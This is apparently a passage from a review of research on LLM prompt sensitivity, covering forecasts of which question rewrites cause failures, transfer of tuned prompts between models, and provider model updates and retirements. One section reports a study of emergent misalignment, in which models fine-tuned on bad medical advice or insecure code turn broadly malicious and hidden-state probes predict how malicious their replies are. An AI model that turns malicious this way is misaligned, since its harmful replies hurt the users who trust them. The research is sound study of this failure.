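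*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studies an LLM judge that compares replies to the requests in Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user prompts. It takes the margin from a separate run and measures it as the strength of the judge's stated preference, not as a gap between token scores. Changing the judge's instructions altered its verdict most often where the margin was small. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed also altered verdicts more often at small margins, on 43.4% of the requests with a margin of zero but only about 5% of those at the two highest margins. A tester who uses small margins to find items that are sensitive to wording will therefore also pick up many that are unstable for other reasons.

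A model's hidden states can reveal some fragility before it writes anything. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to predict which physics questions are sensitive to a superficial shortcut. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.747 from a single version of each question. Averaging over four versions raises this only to 0.760 (95% interval 0.675 to 0.838). A classifier using only the prompt's words reaches 0.651. Sensitive questions are often hard, but the probe still reaches 0.738 after correcting for what correctness explains, so it detects more than difficulty.

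### Forecasting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues' experiments on rewritten questions provide the strongest evidence that flips can be predicted. They rewrote each of 500 MMLU questions using six published methods, such as adding red herrings or turning sentences into the form "it is X that...". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly but failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites (8.06%). Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568 (7.20%). Both models chose an option letter without reasoning first.

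Hu and colleagues began with the straight-line approximation. For each wrong option $j$, let $m_j$ be the correct option's lead over it on the original question, $\mathbf{g}_j$ the gradient of that lead, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the movement of the hidden state. They computed

$$R = \max_{j}\; \frac{-\mathbf{g}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}}{m_j}$$

which is the share of the lead that the rewrite should use up. The forecast is a flip whenever $R$ exceeds 1. This is the calculation with $\cos\theta$ again, using measured values from the middle of the model.

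It failed, with an AUROC of 0.683, lower than for the margin alone. $R$ almost never exceeded 1, even though there were 193 failures. The many layers between that point and the answer evidently change the difference nonlinearly.

They then asked how the difference between the two prompts grows on its way through the model. Their best score combines three numbers:

- $M$, the margin on the original question.
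- $D_{\text{in}}$, the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts at an earlier layer, which is layer 52 in Qwen.
- $G$, the distance at a later layer (54 in Qwen) divided by $D_{\text{in}}$. A value above 1 means that the difference grew.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability of failure, $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1\tilde{M} + w_2\tilde{D}_{\text{in}} + w_3\tilde{G}$$

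A tilde marks a standardised measurement, and the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ come from past results. A larger margin lowers the predicted risk, and a larger distance or more growth raises it. For each test, Hu and colleagues fitted the weights on data that excluded both the type of rewrite and the questions being tested.

| Predictor | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Needs a run on the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
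| Straight-line forecast, mid-model | 0.683 | – | Yes |
| Margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 | No |
| Margin, distance and growth | 0.953 | 0.910 | Yes |

The score worked about equally well on all six kinds of rewrite, with AUROCs from 0.945 to 0.959 in Qwen. Adding the kind of rewrite as an input did not improve it. Very different changes to the wording thus seem to cause failures through shared, measurable quantities, even though the kind of change predicts little by itself.

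The choice of layers and the quality of the rewrites both weaken the result somewhat. Hu and colleagues chose the layers by trying several on these same questions, which probably makes the AUROCs a little too high. The best layers also differ between models (in Gemma they were 38 and 45 of 60), so someone with a new model would have to collect failures and search again. Many of the rewrites may also have changed the task. An AI-assisted audit of the rewrites of 100 questions rejected every example of three of the six kinds. Without the rejected rewrites, the AUROC in Qwen was 0.953, though only 19 failures remained.

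A high AUROC could still come mostly from recognising fragile questions. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the hardest form of the prediction problem by comparing rewrites of the same question, which all share one margin. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites, which gave 625 pairs. The failed rewrite had the larger $D_{\text{in}}$ in 68.0% of pairs and the larger growth in 77.8%, and combining the two measures identified it in 81.4%. Guessing would identify it in 50% of pairs, and knowing only the kind of rewrite did so in 62.1%.

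Of the three inputs, only the margin comes from the original prompt alone. The distance and its growth, which distinguish between rewordings, are available only after the model has run most of its layers on the rewrite (45 of 60 in Gemma, and even more in Qwen). The margin's scores of 0.869 and 0.787 are therefore the only ones in the table for forecasts made before running the rewrite, and they measure only how well the margin ranks questions, not rewordings of the same question.

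The score may be more useful for finding failures than for avoiding model runs. Hu and colleagues used it to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions without looking at the model's answers. Of the rewrites they selected, 20.0% made the model fail, compared with 2.5% of those the score rated low-risk.

### Another test and another order of options

Hu and colleagues also applied the score, with its weights unchanged, to ReClor, a test of logical reasoning about short passages. The score predicted an average failure risk of 9.99%, but only 15 of Qwen's 604 rewrites (2.48%) failed. It still ranked the rewrites well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but the margin alone reached 0.956. A variant that uses the later distance instead of the growth reached 0.978, although Hu and colleagues developed it after seeing the first result. The differences between these AUROCs are uncertain because so few rewrites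 failed.

They applied the straight-line approximation again, this time at layer 54, to nearly the same rewrites. Adding it to the three measurements raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, so the direction of the movement is highly informative once the answer is almost complete. This result is based on 14 failures, and the calculation requires knowing the correct answer and running the model on both prompts.

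A rewrite may make a model fail only when the answer options appear in a particular order. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues rewrote another 250 ReClor questions and presented each version with its four options in four different orders, moving each option along by one place at a time. They kept the 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in the original wording under every order. Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 made the model fail under at least one order. Of those 32, 28 caused a failure under only one order, three under two, one under three, and none under all four.

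So most of these rewrites cause a failure only in combination with a particular order of options. Sclar and colleagues similarly found that accuracy changed unpredictably from one format to the next, and that the effect of an edit depended on the rest of the layout. There were 37 failures across the four orders, so a tester who used only one order would typically have found about nine of the 32 vulnerable rewrites.

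### What an alarm is worth

An AUROC describes how well a score ranks cases, but a tester who acts on the score needs to know how many of its alarms are right. This depends on how common failures are. Suppose a score raises the alarm for 90% of the rewrites that will fail (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 88% of those that won't (its specificity). That is roughly what an AUROC of 0.95 can provide. If a share $r$ of all rewrites fails, the share of alarms that are right is

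$$\frac{0.90\,r}{0.90\,r + 0.12\,(1-r)}$$

At a failure rate of 8%, as on the MMLU rewrites, the score flags 72 of the 80 failures in every 1,000 rewrites. It also flags about 110 of the 920 safe rewrites, so about 40% of its flags are correct. At a failure rate of 2.5%, close to the rate on ReClor, it flags 22 or 23 of the 25 failures and 117 of the 975 safe rewrites. Only about 16% of its flags are correct in this case, because failures are rarer and the score still flags the same share of safe rewrites.

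The absence of an alarm is more informative, because at the 8% failure rate only about 1% of the rewrites without an alarm fail. A tester could use such a score to decide which rewrites to check first, though most of the checks would find nothing wrong. Refusing to answer whenever there is an alarm would be much worse, because the system would withhold more good answers than bad ones.

### Random endings and a fitted direction

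Hidden states also help predict changes in longer replies, at least in one unusual setting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly malicious after further training on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*). They asked how much small prompt changes alter the malice of the replies and whether the change is predictable.

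Li and colleagues took eight questions and made 200 versions of each by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. They sampled 30 replies to each version, had another model score each reply for malice from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores. Across the versions of a question, the average score varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. They also tested 100 paraphrases of the questions.

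One candidate predictor was distance. For prompts on different subjects, it had worked well: the closer a prompt's hidden state lay to those of the harmful training examples, the more malicious the reply, with an average correlation of −0.73. Another was a direction from earlier research that is supposed to separate malicious replies from harmless ones. The third was a new direction, fitted for each model on several hundred other prompts. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the hidden state on prompt $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average over the training examples and $y_i$ for the malice score, they chose the direction $\mathbf{v}$ that minimises

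$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left((\mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\mathbf{v} - y_i\right)^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

The last term keeps $\mathbf{v}$ small so that it does not fit noise in the data. The prediction for a new prompt is $(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\mathbf{v}$. The table shows how each predictor correlated with the malice scores across versions of the same question. Distance would need a strongly negative correlation to be a useful predictor.

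| Model and harmful training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Earlier direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Random ending | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random ending | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
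| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random ending | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance failed as a predictor when the prompts were versions of one question, and the earlier direction worked reliably in only one case. The fitted direction had a positive correlation in every case, from 0.33 to 0.75. Even a string of random tokens therefore has partly predictable effects, and a rule learned from differences between unrelated prompts also applies to differences between versions of one prompt. As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the direction of the movement held information that was missing from its size.

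The correlations were weakest for paraphrases, which resemble real users' prompts more than random endings do. Li and colleagues sorted the versions of each question into 20 groups by predicted value and correlated the group averages. This removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so the correlations overstate how well the method predicts single cases. The results also can't be converted into a flip rate, because they measure degree of malice rather than whether a right answer became wrong.

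The prediction applies the fitted direction to hidden states from the model before the harmful training, averaged over the tokens of a reply. A tester could therefore make the prediction without running the retrained model on the new prompt. The original model would still have to process every version of the prompt and write a reply to it. Fitting the direction also takes several hundred scored replies from the retrained model.

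## Carrying a tested prompt to another model

A team that changes models may be able to keep the prompt that tested best on the old one, depending on what it needs. The prompt may still work without being the best one for the new model, and even if accuracy stays the same, the new model may get different questions wrong. Most of the published evidence is about whether the best prompt stays the best, and it is mostly discouraging.

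### When the format decides which model wins

The problem was first noticed in comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues measured how often one model's lead over another turns into a deficit when both change to a different format. If $a_M(p)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ under format $p$, they estimated

$$\Pr\left[\,a_{M'}(p') - a_M(p') \ge d \;\middle|\; a_M(p) - a_{M'}(p) \ge d\,\right]$$

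When one model led another by at least two percentage points under one prompt format, there was about a one in seven chance that it trailed by at least two points under another format. The probability was 0.141 when comparing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B, and 0.140 when comparing Llama 2 7B with Falcon 7B.

More test questions would not have settled which model was better. Each comparison used 1,000 questions, and both the lead and the deficit were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals between the two Llama models and 47% of those between the other pair.

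A leaderboard that gives every model the same format is therefore less fair than it looks. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on average over all reasonable formats, and the lead varies between formats in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. A leaderboard that uses one randomly chosen format will then put B ahead 23% of the time. Averaging over ten formats reduces this to about 1%, while keeping one format and using ten times as many questions leaves it close to 23%. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of accuracy over several formats.

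The figure of 0.14 comes from old models, scored by the probabilities they gave to the options. Hua and colleagues got steadier rankings with an LLM judge, so reversals are probably rarer under that kind of scoring, though they still happen.

The ranking of recent models can also change when each model gets its own prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with six prompt optimizers, which are programs that try new instructions or solved examples and keep those that raise the score. With a one-sentence instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of 559 chess puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna 31.7% and Muse Spark 1.2 31.9%. With the best optimizer for each model, Flash Lite reached 33.9% and Muse Spark 32.7%, while no optimizer improved Luna's average. Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark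 is within the variation between runs, but its lead over Luna exceeds it.

### Does the best prompt stay the best?

Sclar and colleagues also took pairs of formats and checked whether the one that did better on one model did better on another. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. If accuracies follow a normal distribution and a share $s$ of pairs have the same order on both models, the correlation between the two models' accuracies is $r = \sin(\pi(s - 0.5))$.

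| Models | Pairs in the same order | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 57.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B | 55.9% | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B and its instruction-trained version | 61.1% | 0.34 |

Sampling error explains only part of this disagreement. On a typical task, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 4 points, while sampling 1,000 questions adds a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

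*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), compared whole templates written by people. Sadrieh trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on 48 datasets with an average of 6.3 templates each, then identified each model's best and worst template on each dataset. The two models had the same best template on about 30% of the datasets and the same worst template on about 43%, whereas random picks would agree on roughly 16%. One model's best template is thus a useful hint about the other's, but a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong template on about 70% of the datasets.

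The higher agreement on the worst templates might mean that some templates have faults that make any model perform worse. But the difference between 30% and 43% is about six datasets, which could be chance. Some of the agreement may also come from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference. Templates in this collection can call for differently worded answers, and some wordings may be easier to match whichever model is answering.

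Even for one model, the best template can depend on the question. For each dataset, Sadrieh measured the gap in average score between the best and worst templates, and the gap between the best and worst templates on each question, averaged over the questions. The two would be equal if the same templates were best and worst on every question. Over four models and 11 test datasets, the first gap was on average 54% smaller than the second. This somewhat overstates how much the best template depends on the question, because with up to 15 templates, a single odd answer can create a gap on that question. Still, a template's lead over a whole dataset is often the sum of many gains and losses on particular questions, and another model may not have the same ones.

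The widest range of results comes from *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025). Six models rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from one to four stars, given only the title and abstract. The 58 prompts differed in small ways, such as saying "grade" instead of "rate", mentioning that the rating was based on the title and abstract, or allowing fractions of a star. Prompt quality was measured as the correlation between the model's ratings and one expert's.

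The study then correlated the quality of the 58 prompts between each pair of models. The correlations ranged from −0.68 for Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 mini to 0.52 for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Eleven of the 15 were positive, but the average was only 0.14. A developer who moved Gemma 3's best prompt to GPT-4.1 mini would have done worse than with a random one.

That negative correlation depends on fewer differences than the number of prompts suggests, because many of the 58 share the same few phrases. Prompts that mentioned the title and abstract did badly on Gemma 3 and best on GPT-4.1 mini, while prompts that allowed fractions did well on Gemma 3 and badly on GPT-4.1 mini. Two phrases that affect the models in opposite ways are enough to produce much of the −0.68, and prompts for another task might not contain any such phrase.

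### Prompts that carry over

Some prompts help on models they were not written for. In the chess experiment, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the seven other models. Compared with the one-sentence instruction, 31 of these 49 transfers raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two left it the same. If helping and hurting were equally likely, 31 or more gains among the 47 transfers that changed accuracy would occur about 2% of the time.

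However, the 49 results are not independent, because each prompt appears seven times. One prompt was optimized for Jev 1.13, which picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, and it helped all seven other models. Without that prompt, the count is 24 gains to 16 losses, which could easily be chance. The original instruction was also easy to improve on, since it only asked the model to find the best move.

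A prompt's gain on the model it was made for did not predict how well it would work on other models. Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimizer achieved on average when run on DeepSeek directly. Flash Lite's prompt, which had the largest gain on its own model, hurt five of the seven others. Lesort and colleagues mention earlier reports that optimized prompts transfer well from small models to large ones and badly in the other direction, but saw this in only a few cases.

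In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt for one model and tried the result on others. The prompt contained a solved example of turning a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and a logical formula. A program deleted pieces of this example as long as the model's output for two test cases stayed exactly the same. On average it removed 65% of the characters. The identifiers and formulas survived more often than the notes on how one request related to the next.

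Six open models each produced a shortened prompt, which gave 30 transfers from one model to another. At temperature zero, 22 transfers led to output in the required form, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. If the eight transfers that did not are counted as zero, the average falls to 57%. Eight transfers reproduced the full prompt's output exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, with newly shortened prompts, 28 transfers worked, and the average including failures was 70%.

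The very short prompts transferred worst to other models. About 29 tokens of the example were enough for Llama 3.3 70B, but other models were less than 50% accurate with that prompt at temperature zero. A version of about 63 tokens that worked for Qwen 2.5 32B did not work on any other model, while a longer version for the same model, made at the higher temperature, averaged 93.4% on the other five. The deletion program probably removed text that the other models needed. These results come from one example prompt and two test cases, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

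Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, report that prompts their optimizer tuned on DeepSeek-V3 transfer to other models better than prompts from rival optimizers. When their optimizer stalls, it rewrites the prompt to be shorter and more general, dropping instructions that fit only particular cases. Shortening a prompt this way may help transfer, whereas deletion hurts it, because the rewrite removes details specific to a few training questions and keeps the description of the task. But a prompt that transfers better than its rivals may still not be the best one for the new model.

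The clearest pattern comes from a study of LLM judges, in which prompts that suited one small model tended to suit the other small ones, and the same was true of the large models. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested 80 judge prompts, which combined five ways of stating a verdict with four optional features, such as asking for an explanation. Seven open models from three families used each prompt to compare pairs of replies, and the researchers measured how often the verdicts matched human preferences.

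A plausible reason for this is that small models have trouble with complicated instructions about the form of the answer. An example in the prompt helped large models but confused small ones. Other features worked for both groups. For instance, scoring each reply from 0 to 10 was the best way to state a verdict for models of every size.

### What separates the cases

One possible explanation is that a prompt's content carries over to another model but its format does not. A colon or a capital letter gives no information about the task, so its effect depends on what each model learned in training. A definition or a required output structure supplies information that any model needs. This would explain why Sclar's formats so rarely kept their order while most of the shortened examples still worked.

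But not all content carries over. The phrase about the title and abstract was true and relevant, yet it was associated with good results on one model and bad results on another. Solved examples are also content, and in the chess study, an optimizer that only adds them raised Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. A narrower version of the explanation may be right, that only information the model could not have guessed carries over reliably. None of these studies compares how format changes and content changes transfer on the same models and tasks, so both versions are untested.

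Two prompts should also be more likely to keep their order on another model when the difference in quality between them is large. If they are almost equally good on one model, a slight disturbance is enough to reverse their order on the next, whereas a prompt that leaves out the list of permitted answers is likely to do badly on any model. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would sort pairs of prompts by their gap on the first model and count how many keep their order on the second. A large gap does not guarantee that the order will hold. In the article ratings, the prompts differed widely in quality on both Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, but their order on one model was nearly the opposite of their order on the other.

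Researchers have directly tested only one explanation, similarity between models. Salinas and colleagues used the same 80 prompts on models of different sizes and found the two groups. Two other results fit this explanation. In Sclar's comparison, Falcon 7B and its instruction-trained version agreed most. In the article ratings, the best-matched pair was Qwen3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which derives from an older Qwen model.

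Belonging to the same family is a poor guide to whether a prompt will carry over, though. Cao and colleagues found that two sizes of Gemma ranked wordings no more similarly than unrelated models did. The shortened prompt that worked on Qwen 2.5 32B failed on every other model tested, including Qwen 2.5 72B. The judge experiment covers one task and models from 2024, so it is uncertain whether current models still differ by size in this way.

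### What to keep and what to measure again

The test questions and their checked answers remain valid for any model. The candidate prompts are also worth keeping, including those that did worse on the old model, because one of them may do best on the new one. Instructions that settle a real ambiguity, such as which category dates belong to, are worth keeping too, though a quick test should confirm that they still help.

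After a change of model, measured accuracy may drop only because the old scoring program does not recognise the new model's answers, so the program needs checking before anyone trusts its results. In the study of article ratings, each of the models compared with Gemma 3 needed its own program to extract the rating, because their replies took different forms.

Moving a tested prompt to another model requires measuring accuracy again and rechecking the choice of format and solved examples. A list of fragile questions does not carry over, because prompt changes affect different questions on different models. A predictor built on hidden states also has to be refitted.

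The repeat test can be fairly small. Suppose a team tries ten templates on 500 questions, which takes 5,000 calls, and any two templates give different results on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between them is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

A lead of less than about 3 points therefore doesn't justify abandoning the old template. The best of ten templates also tends to score above its true accuracy, so the team should choose the template using one half of the questions and measure its accuracy on the other half.

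A team that has already chosen its model needs only one format that works well enough, as Sclar and colleagues point out, but a team still deciding between models needs to try several formats on each. If it tests the new model only with the prompt it tuned for the old one, the old model has an unfair advantage.

It is also possible to avoid choosing a prompt by averaging over many of them. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, the average of all 58 ratings matched the expert better than the best single prompt did, on every model except Gemma 3:

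| Model | Best single prompt | Average of all 58 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Magistral | 0.206 | 0.286 |

These gains overstate the benefit of varying the wording. Each prompt ran only once on these models, so the comparison is between one rating and the average of 58. Repeating one prompt 58 times might also have helped. The Gemma 3 results allow a fairer comparison because each side has ten ratings. For one typical set of prompts, ten ratings with the same wording had an average correlation of 0.348 with the expert, and ten ratings spread over different wordings had 0.373. The improvement is modest, but the team gets it without knowing which wording suits the new model.

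## Keeping a prompt working when the model is updated

A team can delay switching models but can't avoid it, because providers update the models they rent out and later withdraw the old versions. The new version usually scores better on average, but the team still has to check whether its prompt works, whether another wording would now do better, and which questions are regressions, which the old version answered correctly and the new one does not.

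### Snapshots, moving names and retirement

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. In 2023 OpenAI told customers that it offered snapshots because "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" in a new version, as quoted by a user of its developer forum in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

Some model names move from one snapshot to the next, so a customer who uses such a name can get a different model without changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `chat-latest` moved on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

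A customer can't always tell from a model name whether it will keep referring to the same snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was a pointer to the latest dated snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot and will never refer to a different one. Anthropic changed its naming system between the two.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a fixed name constant but may change the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. The fix improved results on visual tasks without changing the models' names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

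Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. The table shows some retirements from 2026 and early 2027.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Notice | Shutdown |
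|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

Based on these dates, GPT-4.1 customers got three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises in its policy. A team that builds on a new snapshot can expect to replace it within one to two years.

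An update can also remove settings a tester relied on. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or requests for log probabilities, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects a temperature setting for every model. A team that used to test at temperature zero or read the margin from log probabilities may have to rely on repeated runs instead.

### Five versions of GPT-3.5

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) measured early on how model updates affect prompts. They asked each of five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. One test used 1,000 internet comments and the other used 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for software developers. They used four prompts at temperature zero: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity,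 and the short instruction with two solved examples.

They treated every pair of models as a possible update from the older to the newer, which gave ten updates and, with four prompts and two tests, 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 comparisons (58.8%), by more than five points in 33 of them. Counting each update once per test, 11 of 20 (55%) helped some prompts and hurt others. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, and such regressions occurred in 29 of the 33 comparisons where accuracy rose.

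Only two of the models, the March and June 2023 snapshots of `gpt-3.5-turbo`, shared a product name, so most of these pairs are not updates a customer would have received without knowing it. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after the update between those two snapshots.

| Prompt | Internet comments | GitHub discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 76.7 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 82.2 |
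| Short instruction after the text | 74.3 → 74.5 | 79.9 → 86.2 |
| Detailed description | 91.5 → 92.8 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| Short instruction and two examples | 73.3 → 77.4 | 81.6 → 77.6 |

Five of the eight results improved. On the comments, the first prompt's score fell by almost ten points, while the fourth's rose by four. On the GitHub discussions, the short instruction after the text replaced the detailed description as the highest-scoring prompt, but by only 0.6 points, which is a single discussion.

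A later change did more damage. OpenAI retired `text-davinci-003` and offered `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` as its replacement, and the detailed description's accuracy on the comments fell from 93.8% to 73.3%. That prompt had been the best on all four earlier models, but on the new one it was 8.7 points less accurate than the prompt with two examples.

Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so accuracy on them mostly measures how rarely a model calls a non-toxic comment toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would score 95.9%, more than any of the models reached with any prompt. This may explain why the update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points on average but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that the new training method caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a model that had only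 become less likely to call a text toxic would show the same pattern, since 43% of the GitHub discussions were toxic. That change would also fit their finding that 90% of the regressions on GitHub were toxic discussions.

They also tested whether low confidence identifies the answers that an update will change. They ran each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and computed the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all 20 agree. Entropy was higher on average for predictions that changed (0.17 against 0.05 on the comments), but 63.8% of the regressions had an entropy of 0, so a tester who rechecked only the answers that varied would have missed most of them. Confidence may predict changes less well for updates than for rewordings, because an update changes the model itself and can reverse an answer that the old version gave every time.

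An update can also change the form of an answer. Ma and colleagues mention changes in the formatting of generated code, citing a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou.

### Two companies that had to move

Tursio sells software that turns questions in plain English into database queries, making an average of 33 model calls per question. It built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023, then moved to GPT-4.5-preview and, when OpenAI withdrew that model with three months' notice, to GPT-4.1. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts, which had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, passed 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

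Many failures involved details the prompts had left unsaid. GPT-4.1 no longer sorted results by date for questions about a trend "over time" unless the prompt included an explicit instruction to do so. Both new models misinterpreted the column TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.5-preview also inserted messages such as "could not find" that Tursio's program could not process.

OpenAI had warned developers in *Using GPT-4.1* to expect "some prompt migration", because the model follows instructions more literally than earlier ones, which guessed more freely at what the user meant. Tursio rewrote its prompts accordingly. The old instruction for extracting filters was three short sentences followed by examples. The new one specifies the output format and what to return when there are no filters, and tells the model to infer unstated columns. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

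That second 100% is weaker evidence than it looks because Tursio used the failed tests to decide what to rewrite. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that passing such tests does not guarantee the product is ready for a new model, so they collected another 110 questions based on customers' use, including harder ones with implicit conditions.

OpenAI's advice has since changed. *Using GPT-5.5* calls that model "not a drop-in replacement" for its predecessors and recommends starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job. It advises developers to remove step-by-step guidance and, where possible, to enforce the output format through a separate feature instead of the prompt. A team that had added formatting rules for GPT-4.1 would now have to try removing them. GPT-6 Astra is likely to cause a different problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the model more often asks for clarification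 where earlier ones made an assumption, which could stall a system that expects an immediate answer.

A second company, Verint, found that its old prompt needed little change when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. Its question-answering service for call-centre staff handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried the existing prompt on 11 candidate models, most from companies other than Anthropic. Two could not reliably produce the required XML format, and a third needed some formatted examples. Of the remaining nine, six gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets, and the 90% intervals for the improvement excluded zero. One of the six was Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's recommended replacement.

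A stronger model can do better even with a prompt that suits it badly, so this does not show that the old prompt was the best one for the new models. Casey and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by comparing the old prompt with five adapted ones. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in correct answers relative to the old prompt, with 90% intervals. The second test uses the public dataset HotpotQA.

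| Adapted prompt | Verint's own questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's rewriting tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| Optimizer, scored by word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| Optimizer, scored by an LLM judge | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| By hand, also asking for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |

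None of the five was clearly better on both tests. The optimizer's prompts helped on Verint's own questions but raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 2% to 6–8%. The intervals are wide, so a real improvement of two or three points could have gone undetected.

They are wide partly because Casey and colleagues allowed for mistakes by their LLM judge. Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a share $c$ of all answers is correct, the judge accepts

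$$q = t\,c + f\,(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

On Verint's own questions, comparing the judge's grades with human grades gave estimates of 0.905 for $t$ and 0.375 for $f$, so a true improvement of 10 points appears as only 5.3 points in the judge's scores. The intervals include the uncertainty in $t$ and $f$, which were estimated from a small number of hand-graded answers.

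The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tursio's old prompts still passed 98% of its tests, and the failures were concentrated where a prompt relied on the model's guesses. Verint's prompt already told the model which format to use for its reply and to use only the supplied sources. The companies also measured different things. The 2% of tests that failed at Tursio had all passed before, while Verint compared overall rates of correct answers, which can rise even as the answers to some questions get worse.

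### Accuracy rises and fifty answers are lost

Suppose a team tests an update on 1,000 questions and accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Item by item, 50 answers that were right have become wrong and 70 that were wrong have become right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 |

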